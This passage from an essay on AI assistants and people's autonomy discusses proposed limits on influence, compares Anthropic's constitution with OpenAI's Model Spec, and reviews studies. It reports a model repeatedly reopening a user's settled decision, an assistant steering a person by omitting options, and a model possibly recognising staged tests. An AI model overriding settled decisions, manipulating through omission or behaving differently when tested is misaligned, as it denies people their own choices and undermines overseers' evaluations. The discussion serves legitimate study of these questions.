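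Their other constraints would offer little protection in the planning case. One requires that the person does not regret the result, judged by the preferences they have at the end, and a persuaded pharmacist would not regret it. Another forbids the assistant to make factual errors worse, but every statement on both pages is true. Protection therefore depends mostly on the influence limit, and that limit compares average preferences. If the assistant chose the opening page by tossing a coin, its pushes towards her father and towards research could cancel out on average, although the page would still determine what she did. That may be acceptable, since the page she saw would depend on chance rather than a forecast. The assistant would at least be more like the friend who has to mention one plan first without knowing the effect.

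Nobody can observe preferences directly, so someone has to infer them from what people say and do. If the assistant infers them, it supplies the evidence about its own conduct. An outside body could instead randomly assign volunteers to the assistant or to the baseline and compare the two groups. Kanwal and Tran leave the measures and limits for later research, but they argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a superintelligent assistant would face the strictest ones.

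### The rules companies publish

AI companies already give their assistants written rules about people's autonomy. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has issued several versions of its Model Spec since 2024. The table compares the constitution with the 2025 versions of the Model Spec.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
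| Users' autonomy | Claude should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, while caring about their long-term wellbeing | The assistant may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision |
| Independent thinking | Claude should offer balanced views, be wary of promoting its own, and encourage people to reason for themselves | The assistant may not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or omission |
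| Concentration of power | Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, and may never assist the most extreme attempts | OpenAI undertakes not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life |

OpenAI's ban on selective emphasis covers the arranged environment well, because the assistant there kept quiet about research posts to produce a result. It fits the original planning case less well, because that assistant has no agenda but still has to put something first. Anthropic gives Claude a further test, which is that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Christman's question about whether a person would resist a change if they saw how it came about. But Anthropic's test relies on Claude's discomfort, and the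 pharmacist might object to something that Claude would be comfortable disclosing.

The companies differ most on power. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a tyrant has always needed, and to refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd. Such refusals could restore some of the check that people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials. But Claude must then judge which power is legitimate, which is the same difficulty the guardian faces. OpenAI's commitment leaves more of that judgement to the company, so its strength depends on whether the company keeps its word.

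In both cases, users decide on their own goals within limits that a company sets and can change. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic is a partial safeguard, but Anthropic trains Claude and could train its successor differently.

The studies described earlier give only indirect evidence of whether the models comply with these documents, because they did not set out to test that. Sharma and colleagues found Claude making value judgements for users in their main sample, which dates from just before Anthropic published the constitution. In Yang's later tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reopened the simulated executive's decision, while GPT-5.5 carried it out. Asking once whether the executive is sure is consistent with both companies' rules, but repeatedly returning to a settled decision, or quietly substituting another, is hard to reconcile with respecting it.

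Hackenburg and colleagues found that models from both companies were very persuasive when researchers told them to persuade. A rule against an assistant pursuing its own agenda therefore gives users little protection from other people who use the assistant to persuade them. The rules about seizing power are even harder to test, because real attempts are rare and a model may recognise a staged one.

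The pharmacist can read both documents, but she cannot tell from her own conversation whether her assistant followed them. A page that comes first by chance looks the same to her as one that does so because of a forecast. Someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to tell the difference, and she would have more reason to believe the answer if that person did not work for the company.
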